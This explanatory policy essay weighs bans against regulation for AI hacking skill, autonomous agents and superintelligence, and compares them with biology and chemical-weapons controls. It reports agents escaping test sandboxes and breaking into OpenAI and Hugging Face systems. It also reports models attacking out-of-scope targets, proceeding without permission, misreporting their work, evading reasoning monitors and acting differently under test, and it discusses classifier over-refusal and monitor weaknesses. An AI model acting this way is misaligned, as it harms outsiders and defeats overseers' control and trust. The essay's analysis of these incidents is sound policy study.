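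The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after programmers who had done nothing wrong had gone nearly three weeks without it. Its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging, which makes the product slightly worse for these programmers.

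The episode also showed that a legal order can take effect on a hosted model within a day. The order was difficult to apply because it divided customers by nationality, which the company did not record. The company divided them by what they asked for and, for Mythos 5, by where they worked. A DNA supplier that must screen its buyers has time to look them up before shipping the DNA, but an AI company answers in seconds, so it needs to have checked the customer beforehand.

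Anthropic and several Glasswing partners have since started drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would rate each bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond tools already available, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has also promised the government early access to its most capable models for testing. These arrangements are voluntary, although Anthropic says it wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. An executive order of 2 June had already provided for a clearinghouse in which agencies share information about vulnerabilities.

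### Who is refused and who gets more

Because attackers are rare, even a very accurate classifier can refuse more honest requests than malicious ones. If 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers, a classifier that blocks 99 of those and 1 percent of the rest will refuse about 10,000 honest requests, roughly a hundred for every attack it prevents. Anthropic has not published the real proportions, but a wide safety margin increases the share of refused requests that are honest.

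Anthropic softens the effect of blocking a request by passing it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and telling the user, so someone with an ordinary question still gets an answer. The switch is still an irritation for customers who have paid for the best model, and it amounts to a refusal when only that model can do the task.

Many complaints at launch came from outside the security field. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) without switching to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, admitted that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". AI researchers objected to a separate restriction, at first hidden from users, on help with building frontier models. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the restriction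 visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

Defenders have a more lasting complaint, because their ordinary work looks like an attack. If a hospital technician asks Fable 5 to search the hospital's own software for weaknesses, the classifiers block the request by design. Better classifiers will not entirely solve this, because an attacker may use exactly the same words, so the company needs to know who is asking.

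There are several routes to fuller access. Project Glasswing began with large organisations such as Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others. Anthropic gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source projects, whose software much of the world uses for free. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes the Cyber Verification Program that Anthropic set up for Opus 4.7, along with the automatic blocks. Approved biologists can apply for Mythos 5 through a separate scheme. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* says the company will gradually widen access to Mythos 5 through a trusted access programme, and will offer all security teams a set of less powerful tools in the meantime.

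This order of priority is reasonable if the aim is to protect the most people quickly, because a fix to Linux or a major cloud service reaches a huge number of users. But it disadvantages small organisations. AISI's tests suggest that the systems most at risk are small and badly defended, and the people who run them are the least likely to have a security department that could apply for special access. They depend on their suppliers to find the flaws, and then on someone to install the fixes.

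Vetting can also fail because an employee of an approved company may be dishonest, or a criminal may steal an approved account. The trade in botulinum toxin shares this weakness only in part, because a thief who steals toxin from a clinic gets one vial, while someone who gets into a Mythos 5 account can use it until the company notices. But Anthropic can monitor the account and close it, whereas a pharmacist has no such control over pills after selling them.

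### When open models catch up

All of this depends on the weights staying on the company's servers. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, and predicts that other companies will develop abilities like Mythos's. The estimate covers models in general, so the gap in hacking could be longer or shorter. Not all Chinese developers publish their weights, but enough do that a restricted skill is likely to become freely available in well under two years.

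This has partly happened for the easier half of hacking. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw when someone points to the right piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so the claim does not show that those models match Mythos Preview. Restricted access probably matters most for exploit development, where the new model's lead was clearest.

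Once an open model can do what Mythos Preview did in April 2026, its developer cannot screen its users, and no government can withdraw it as the United States withdrew Fable 5. Restrictions on equally capable hosted models would then mostly hinder defenders, and companies would have good reason to relax those restrictions and keep the strict rules for newer models.

Restricted access therefore gives defenders a head start of some months, and its value depends on what they do with it. Epoch found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. Some of that increase may be due to sudden funding for the search, and not only to a better model. But a flaw remains dangerous until a programmer writes, tests and publishes a repair and every organisation that uses the software installs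 it. IAPS sees this delay as the main danger, because AI has sped up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install it may be worse off than before.

Developers of open models decide for themselves whether a release is safe enough, and they tend to judge it against what is already available. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assessed an open model built for programming and found that it was no better at hacking than other open models, which supported a rating of "moderate" risk. The assessment did not include deliberately retraining the model for attacks, though this is planned. This comparison is a sensible way to measure what one release adds. But if every developer uses it, each can publish a model slightly better than the last and correctly report that it added little,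 while the hacking skill available to everyone keeps rising.

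## Autonomous agents and proposals to ban superintelligence

In planning the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out to guard against misuse by customers and, separately, against the model taking actions that nobody had authorised. Such actions matter most with agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each step. An agent that can work alone for a day is worth more than one that needs attention every few minutes, but it can also do more damage before anyone notices.

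The extreme case is superintelligence, an AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. Some researchers fear nobody could control it if its aims differed from ours. They want governments to ban it, and many of them believe companies could still sell most of their current products.

### Why customers pay for persistence

An agent's value depends largely on how much work it can finish unsupervised. A lawyer who has to check each step of an agent's work, for example, saves little time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents its two models of November 2026 mainly as able to do such work, including valuation workbooks, legal assignments that draw on many documents, and "multistep agentic workflows".

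Such work has become very cheap. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a new simulated company network that AISI, the UK institute, spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra, without the public version's safeguards, broke into it in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. Paying someone $50 an hour to watch an agent for that long would cost $750, more than four times as much as the agent itself, so customers have a strong reason to let agents run unsupervised.

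The persistence that makes an agent useful also makes it harder to contain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction on what they could access. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way past the restriction. A mathematician wants a model to try again after a failed proof, but it is difficult to teach the same model to distinguish obstacles it should overcome from restrictions it should obey.

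Long tasks also make supervision harder. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that no one would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews its whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When the company replayed earlier cases of misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The first version of the monitor interrupted people more than necessary, which reduced the convenience that makes an agent attractive.

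### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a website where AI developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

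According to Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would help them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. This is a small example of what worries supporters of a ban. An AI can harm people without being hostile to them if it pursues a goal by means its developers never intended.

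The break-in shows that a leading company could not reliably contain its own models, though a hacking test with weakened safeguards is too unusual a setting for estimating how often an office worker's agent will misbehave. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs of models escaping their test environments. The behaviour had emerged by May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and the company concluded that alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend) had failed as much as security had.

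AISI had similar trouble. While it was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published an investigation of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). By late October, OpenAI's wider review of its agents' activity had led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

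### Is obedience part of the product?

Botulinum toxin and hacking skill both have lawful buyers who want the harmful effect, but hardly anyone wants an agent that ignores its limits. A manager who asks for a report on a supplier does not expect the agent to break into the supplier's computers for the figures. Customers value obedience, so a company that improves it may earn more. This is an advantage for AI that the argument from cost does not include.

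OpenAI evidently thinks obedience helps sell its models, since its *GPT-6 Astra* introduces that model as both the most intelligent and the best aligned in the world. Some disobedience is also due to incompetence. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. A company would want to fix that problem even if it cared only about sales. Disobedient agents can also harm customers. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI found more than 50 instances in which agents had uploaded images from ChatGPT users to photo-sharing sites.

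But the harm often falls on someone other than the user. OpenAI's agents were not working for Hugging Face, nor were other agents working for the government departments whose websites they targeted. If an agent finds the right answer by accessing a system without permission, its user may be satisfied and never learn how it did so. The market rewards obedience to the user, which is only part of what everyone else needs.

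Buyers also find it hard to judge whether an agent will obey instructions. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in simulations of the internet, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope, such attacks became occasional but did not stop.

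Astra improved on its predecessors in that it often asked for permission, which they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably came from a machine. A human supervisor who said no might have prevented some of these attacks. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed that the setting was simulated, and OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use, but it is better evidence about the trend. The newer model was more capable and, in this test, far more likely to exceed its instructions, although OpenAI was advertising it as the best aligned.

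OpenAI staff describe a conflict between obedience and usefulness. In late September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was less prone to giving up when a task became hard, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

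Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prevent an agent from forgetting its instructions or embarrassing its user. They have less reason to stop one that gets excellent results by slightly exceeding its authority, and hardly any to prevent a rare disaster whose victims are strangers. The shelving shows that a company will sometimes choose an obedient agent over a persistent one, at least when outsiders are watching closely.

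### What the pauses cost

After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored each kind of work as it became safe enough. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to sell. That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for the cost.

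The only running cost it estimates is for monitoring, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. A company could absorb that cost if its competitors had to do the same, but a company that bore it alone would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits.

A second pause followed when a research model gained limited internet access during training on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, according to Mint. That was too slow under the rules OpenAI had described in August, which required teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and internal use with tools for its most capable models. It had agents attack its defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed on 1 October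 without internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The two training pauses total 25 days, about 7 percent of a year. They affected research and future products, but customers could apparently keep using the models already on sale. The pauses were therefore much less disruptive than an order to withdraw a product, like the one that affected Anthropic's customers in June.

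Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra affected a product more directly, but only briefly. OpenAI still sold GPT-6 Astra and also began selling GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model in the new generation. It kept the base model for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the most expensive stage of training was not wasted. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November. Customers therefore waited between about two and a half and seven weeks, depending on the intended release date in October. The replacement cost 20 percent less per token than GPT-6 Astra and, by OpenAI's account, did better on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

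OpenAI probably lost some sales, though nobody outside the company knows how many. Investors had not abandoned it for holding back its best model. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had postponed its stock-market listing until the following year, but Bloomberg does not connect the delay with the pauses.

The extra weeks improved safety less than one might hope. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety assessment, which found GPT-6.2 Astra similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The new model also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI had avoided releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it considered worse than its predecessor, but the replacement was not clearly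 more obedient. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

These events suggest that a leading company can tolerate a delay of some weeks, but they are weak evidence about a year-long pause, during which Anthropic and others could take its customers. OpenAI seems to want restraint beyond its own company. Engadget quotes its view that the industry cannot "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, took this as an opportunity to ask a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight.

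### Where people would draw the line

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning a system that beats people at essentially everything. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The signatories do not ask companies to stop selling AI tools, which they expect to bring great benefits. The statement is only a few sentences long and does not explain how an inspector would recognise a superintelligent system before someone finished building it.

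A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, tries to solve that problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training above a fixed amount of computation, as well as research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. Companies could keep selling existing models that are safe enough, and could build small new ones. MIRI set the limit below the largest models of the time because it does not know how much further anyone can safely go. A limit on computation is easier to check than a rule about superintelligence, but it costs much more, since companies could no longer offer customers a substantially better model each year.

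In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the systems to avoid are those that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may excel at its task, but it is narrow and does not act alone, while a driverless car acts alone but does little except drive. Aguirre would let companies sell such tools under fairly light rules. Systems with all three traits would face strict legal liability and need a strong safety case, and a cap on computation would rule out superintelligence altogether.

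His scheme would have left most AI products unaffected a few years ago, but by late 2026 it would be more disruptive. An agent that drafts contracts, writes software and works unsupervised for 15 hours has a good deal of all three traits, and it is the product that companies advertise most prominently. A regulator could still permit such an agent by limiting how long it works or what it can access. The boundary between permitted and prohibited products would then fall among mainstream commercial products.

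Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether the dangerous kind of system is necessary. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes very high ability spread across many services, each with a limited task, budget and time. To design an engine, one service might propose designs, another might test them in simulation and a third might estimate the costs, while engineers choose among the results. No single system would need lasting goals. Drexler mainly describes how AI could develop and does not propose a ban. If his model were made a rule, it would limit each system to a bounded task, which would exclude open-ended agents with broad aims but allow companies to sell almost any specific result.

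*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes separating understanding from action. Its "Scientist AI" would form theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, but have no goals and take no actions. A drug company could ask it which of two molecules is more likely to work, and the company's staff would decide what to do with the answer. The paper offers this system as an alternative to superintelligent agents, rather than a ban on agents. The Scientist AI could also guard whatever agents people build anyway, by estimating the chance of serious harm before an agent acts and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

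The guard is probably the easiest of these ideas to sell. OpenAI already uses computing power to run separate systems that watch its agents. A better guard would make the existing product safer without requiring customers to give it up. But to stop a model more capable than any today, the guard must recognise dangerous plans that people might not understand, and no one has built a Scientist AI that can do this.

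### Predictors, agents and unmarked steps

One objection, which applies especially to Bengio's proposal, is that a short program can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. The program asks the system what a skilled person would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. Developers built many early agents from chatbots in much this way. Whether such a system is a safe adviser or an agent therefore depends partly on what its owner connects it to.

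A company that hosts the model instead of publishing its weights can refuse to connect its answers to tools and can watch for customers who do so themselves. Bengio and colleagues also reply that how a model learns matters. Developers reward today's agents for completing tasks, which can teach them to cheat. An honest predictor would have no incentive to deceive the person questioning it, and could warn that a plan was dangerous. An agent built on it might therefore be safer than one trained to win. But it would still serve its user's goal, so this approach does not protect against a dangerous user.

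Even if non-agentic AI is possible, customers may not want it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that a company that lets its system act will beat one that requires a person to approve each step, because waiting for approval slows the work down. He added that a system can learn more when it chooses its own actions. Events since then have supported his commercial prediction. OpenAI compares its new models on multistep professional work and advertises how much they finish for a given price.

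Supporters of tools can reply that this preference depends on who pays for accidents, since customers now keep the savings while other people may bear the harm. If developers had to pay in full whenever their agents broke into someone's computers, which is the aim of Aguirre's liability rules, their prices would have to cover the risk, and some customers would choose supervised tools. Liability works less well for the worst cases, because no company could pay for a catastrophe, and a sufficiently bad one might leave no courts to hear claims.

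Drexler replies that customers want results, which limited services can also provide. This is true of a translation or an engine design, but less convincing for running a project, where the customer's main difficulty is coordinating the pieces. A company could assign the coordination to another AI service, but if that service has a broad goal and plenty of time, the whole arrangement has become an agent. Its safety would then depend on the limits placed on it, and competition would push companies to loosen every one of them.

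The objection that no step towards superintelligence is recognisable as one is harder to answer. Biologists can at least say what they must not create, because a mirror cell either reproduces or it doesn't. AI developers release a slightly better model every few months, and each looks like an ordinary product. If they trained a superintelligence, they might not realise it until they used it.

Tests offer some warning, but their designers have not been good at predicting what the next model can do. Engadget reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break into its simulated network, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on the first attempt. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. A rule that took effect only after clear proof of superintelligence would probably come too late.

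The usual reply is that laws often draw lines on continuous scales. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour saves lives even though nothing special happens to a car at that speed. A government could likewise choose a measurable quantity, such as the computation used in training, and set the limit well short of the likely danger. This is a good answer to the claim that no line is possible, but the limit would also ban the harmless and valuable systems between it and the real danger. That gap has to be wider when people know less about where the danger begins.

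This explains why supporters and critics of a ban can describe its cost so differently. A ban on superintelligence itself would not take any existing products off the market, just as a ban on mirror organisms would not. It would cost very little at first but would be hard to enforce in time. A ban with a safety margin as wide as MIRI's would be easier to enforce, but it would stop companies from selling better agents to accountants and lawyers, and they would have to give up much of the growth that their investors expect.

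### Automated AI research

AI companies also use their models to develop new ones. The models write code for experiments, run the experiments and analyse the results. If they took over most of this work, each generation could help build the next one faster, and people might have too little time to find out whether the new models were safe. Amodei's policy proposals list the ability to automate AI research among the four that outside testers should examine.

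GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released to customers after rating it "High" for AI self-improvement, according to the assessment thezvi quotes. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework described that level as roughly like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reserved its top level, "Critical", for something close to fully automated research.

Limiting automated AI research would not have to take anything away from current customers. A bank could keep using Astra for its spreadsheets even if OpenAI stopped its own agents from starting large training runs. Similarly, a funder can stop the riskiest experiments on viruses while the rest of the laboratory carries on. But those experiments led to no known product, whereas AI research produces the models that a company will sell next year. A company that slowed down alone would soon have worse products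 than its rivals.

The limit would also have to separate automated research from ordinary programming. OpenAI says many of its employees use GPT-6.2 Sol by default for both technical and non-technical work, so a rule against any help from AI would disrupt almost everything they do. A narrower rule could let agents write code and analyse results but require people to choose the experiments and approve every large training run. This would preserve much of the time saved on routine work, but their approval could become a formality over the years if staff no longer had time to understand the proposals.

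Safety research would need an exception because it relies on the same tools. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Agents found many of the weaknesses OpenAI repaired during the September pause. The exception would be difficult to police because safety research can also improve products. For example, when OpenAI trained a model to remember its instructions during long tasks, the training made the model safer and improved the product.

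Selling a model with these abilities creates another gap. If OpenAI limited only its own use of Astra, another AI company could buy access and use it for the same research. A seller can try to prevent this, as Anthropic did by restricting the use of Fable 5 to help build frontier models, and the complaints from AI researchers show that some customers would notice. Government rules would need to cover both internal use and sales, and treat competing developers alike.

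It would also need to see inside the companies, since a firm's use of its own model can't be seen in the products it sells. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, examine its internal systems, including some of its controls, in a pilot review that they reported on in October. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Drug companies once resisted giving foreign weapons inspectors this kind of access. METR and Redwood Research came at OpenAI's invitation, but an inspector enforcing a limit on automated research would need the right to return without one.

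## When a ban fits and when regulation does

When a government bans an activity, people lose whatever benefit it gave them. The size of that loss varies widely across the seven cases, and so do the rules governments have chosen.

| Case | Hazard | Product | Where they part | Cost of parting | Rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced pathogens | A pandemic that starts in a laboratory | None known | At the experiment | Low for bird flu; higher if officials include tuberculosis | US ban on federal funding |
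| Mirror organisms | Infections that immune systems miss | None; mirror-molecule drugs don't need the organism | At the organism, or earlier at the mirror ribosome | Very low today | US ban on federal funding; voluntary restraint |
| Botulinum toxin | A poison weapon | Botox and its competitors | At the quantity, the holder and the purpose | Licences and factory security | Legal as a medicine, banned as a weapon, no foreign inspections |
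| Made-to-order DNA | Parts of a dangerous virus | Synthetic genes | At each order | Usually a few dollars an order | Certified suppliers for US grant holders from October 2027; elsewhere mostly voluntary |
| Dangerous biology in AI models | Help with making pathogens | Chatbots and biology models | In the training data | Little computation, but worse tools for virologists | No law requires exclusion |
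| Hacking skill | Cyberattacks | Coding assistants | Mostly at the customer and the request | Honest requests refused | Mostly company policy |
| Autonomous agents and superintelligence | Systems that exceed their instructions or escape control | Agents that work unsupervised | Disputed: at autonomy, generality or scale | Low for superintelligence alone; very high with a wide safety margin | No ban; voluntary pauses |

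The US government refuses outright to fund only two of these seven, neither of which has a known product. Withdrawing public money works in those cases because hardly anyone else would pay for the research. Where a product has buyers, governments and companies have tried to control who gets it, how much they get and what they do with it.

Both biology and AI have cases where the danger can be separated from the product and cases where it cannot. Nobody could sell Botox without botulinum toxin, or synthetic genes without equipment that could also make part of a virus. But the developers of one AI model for DNA left out the viruses that infect people and still produced a tool that suits most biologists. The common argument compares one of the easiest cases in the table, from biology, with one of the hardest, from AI.

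Some rows also break the pattern. Superintelligence has no customers, yet no government has banned it, largely because the products companies already sell are steps toward it. Botulinum toxin can't be chemically separated from the medicine, but a regulator can control it fairly well within its own country because lawful users need so little. Most customers lose almost nothing when a chatbot leaves out dangerous biology, yet no law requires companies to leave it out.

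### The arithmetic of a ban

The figures in this part are invented to show how the size of a product affects the decision. Suppose an activity has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. Its expected cost is $1 billion a year. This is an average over a very long time, and in nearly every year no harm occurs.

If the activity is worth $50 million a year, a ban prevents twenty times as much expected harm as it costs. At $100 billion a year, the ban costs a hundred times the expected harm it prevents, and would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of disaster were above 10 percent.

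Now suppose a safeguard removes 80 percent of the risk and costs 0.5 percent of the larger activity's value. It costs $500 million a year and prevents $800 million in expected harm, so its benefits exceed its cost, though by a fairly thin margin. If it cost 0.8 percent, it would only break even.

The safeguard also weakens the case for a ban, which now has to justify itself by the $200 million of expected harm that remains. For the $50 million activity it still can. For the $100 billion activity, the yearly chance of disaster would have to be nearly 50 percent, up from 10, before a ban did better than the safeguard. In general, let *p* be the yearly chance of the disaster, *H* the harm, *V* the value of the activity, *r* the share of the risk that the safeguard removes and *c* the share of the value that it costs. A ban is better than the safeguard when

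(1 − *r*) × *p* × *H* > (1 − *c*) × *V*.

Nobody knows *p* or *H* for any of the seven cases, and this matters much more for a large product than for a small one. With no safeguard available, a ban on the $50 million activity would break even at a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000. People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten or more can therefore agree on the ban, which may be why a sceptic about mirror bacteria can still accept a rule against building them. For a $100 billion product, whether a ban is justified depends on which of those estimates is right.

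### Permanent harm and harm to outsiders

In the calculations so far, the disaster costs $1 trillion once and the world then recovers. Suppose instead that it costs $1 trillion every year forever. If people value money 2 percent less for each year they have to wait for it, those losses are equivalent to $50 trillion today. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of this disaster then has an expected cost of $50 billion a year, and an outright ban on the $100 billion activity breaks even at a yearly chance of 1 in 500. If the safeguard is available and works as well against this disaster, the ban breaks even at about 1 in 100.

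No one can sensibly put a monetary value on human extinction. Anyone who assigns it an enormous value can justify banning almost anything that carries some risk of it. Cost-benefit analysis is then no longer useful for deciding on a ban, and people have to argue about whether the danger is real and whether the ban would reduce it.

The risk of permanent harm also makes delay more valuable, because a developer who waits can still release a system next year, but one who releases it now may be unable to take it back. Suppose a new system has a 90 percent chance of bringing $1 trillion in benefits and a 10 percent chance of doing $20 trillion in permanent damage. Releasing it now would lose $1.1 trillion on average. If a year of study reduced the benefits by a tenth but revealed which outcome to expect, the developer could release the system only if it was beneficial, for an average gain of $810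 billion.

That example depends on people learning something during the year of study. In the mathematical model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people can learn about a technology by using it more, which is risky when the effects are irreversible, or by waiting, which delays benefits they want soon. The model supports a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn. The paper also concludes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, since stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. That conclusion was published in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Three years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety, because even with a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk, three years would nearly always pass without one.

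Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if a government can still act once it has it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to act, or be able to act only at great expense, even if everyone agrees by then that restraint is necessary. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Companies and small groups are publishing methods for training a model across scattered machines, which would be harder to find than one big data centre. AI companies are also racing to automate their own research. Nobody knows how far any of these trends can go before control is lost, so the paper argues for measures now that would keep a later halt possible. These measures could cost far less than a halt, so they are attractive even to someone who thinks a halt will probably never be necessary.

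The other complication is that a company doesn't bear the whole loss, so it would not do the sums above. Suppose the owner of the $100 billion activity could pay at most $20 billion in damages before going bankrupt. Its expected loss from the original disaster is then only $20 million a year. The safeguard would save it $16 million and cost it $500 million, so it would turn down a measure that prevents $800 million of expected harm to everyone. This is a reason for the law to require the safeguard, but it does not by itself justify a ban.

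Adding up dollars also lets a gain to a customer cancel a loss to a stranger. Someone who dies in a pandemic, or whose hospital loses its records to a hacker, may never have used the product or agreed to the risk. It is therefore reasonable to demand a wider margin of benefit over harm than a simple sum would require. The same fault can make a ban look less harmful than it is, as with the tuberculosis suspensions.

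When a dangerous capability can't be separated from profitable products, banning it therefore means giving up more benefits. The ban can still be right if the danger is large and permanent and no safeguard comes close to dealing with it, but even a ban that gives up little can be a mistake if it stops useful work without reducing the risk.

### Laws that follow commercial use

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced this problem in the 1980s and early 1990s, since many of the ingredients of chemical weapons are also ordinary industrial goods. They sorted chemicals into three schedules, according to criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carries out the treaty.)

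Schedule 1 is for chemicals that armies have developed or used as weapons, or could easily use as weapons, and that have "little or no use" for permitted purposes. The nerve agent sarin is an example. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not produce them in large commercial quantities. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used in inks and dyes and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

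A chemical's schedule depends on more than its toxicity. The criteria for Schedules 2 and 3 describe lethal chemicals in almost the same words, and a chemical that has been used in war can still belong in Schedule 3. The clearest difference is that industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in larger quantities for lawful purposes. These more valuable chemicals get lighter routine controls, which is consistent with weighing harm against benefit when two chemicals are similarly dangerous and one has a much larger lawful market.

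The schedules determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical, but whether it counts as a chemical weapon depends on its purpose. A government that fills shells with phosgene therefore breaks the treaty, just as one that uses sarin does. The lighter controls on Schedule 3 are tolerable partly because inspectors can also follow up a specific suspicion. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes challenge inspections, which one member can request against another. They can begin within 12 hours of notice, and the accused state may not refuse them. The treaty has not stopped every violation. Syria, for example, used chemical weapons while it was a member.

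Most AI systems would fall in the middle of such a scheme, but the European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by basing many of its rules on how a system is used. NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement* reports that the Act's first prohibitions, which took effect in February 2025, cover practices such as manipulative AI tools and social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or character. General-purpose models remain legal, but developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks.

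A newer prohibition shows how a law can treat a capability that nobody can remove from ordinary products. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Programs that show shoppers how clothes would look on them, or draw anatomy for medical students, need much of the same capability. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore leave companies free to develop it. A company may not sell a system intended to make the banned images, and it may sell a general system that foreseeably produces them only if it has taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Users break the law if they make such images with any system, even a lawful one.

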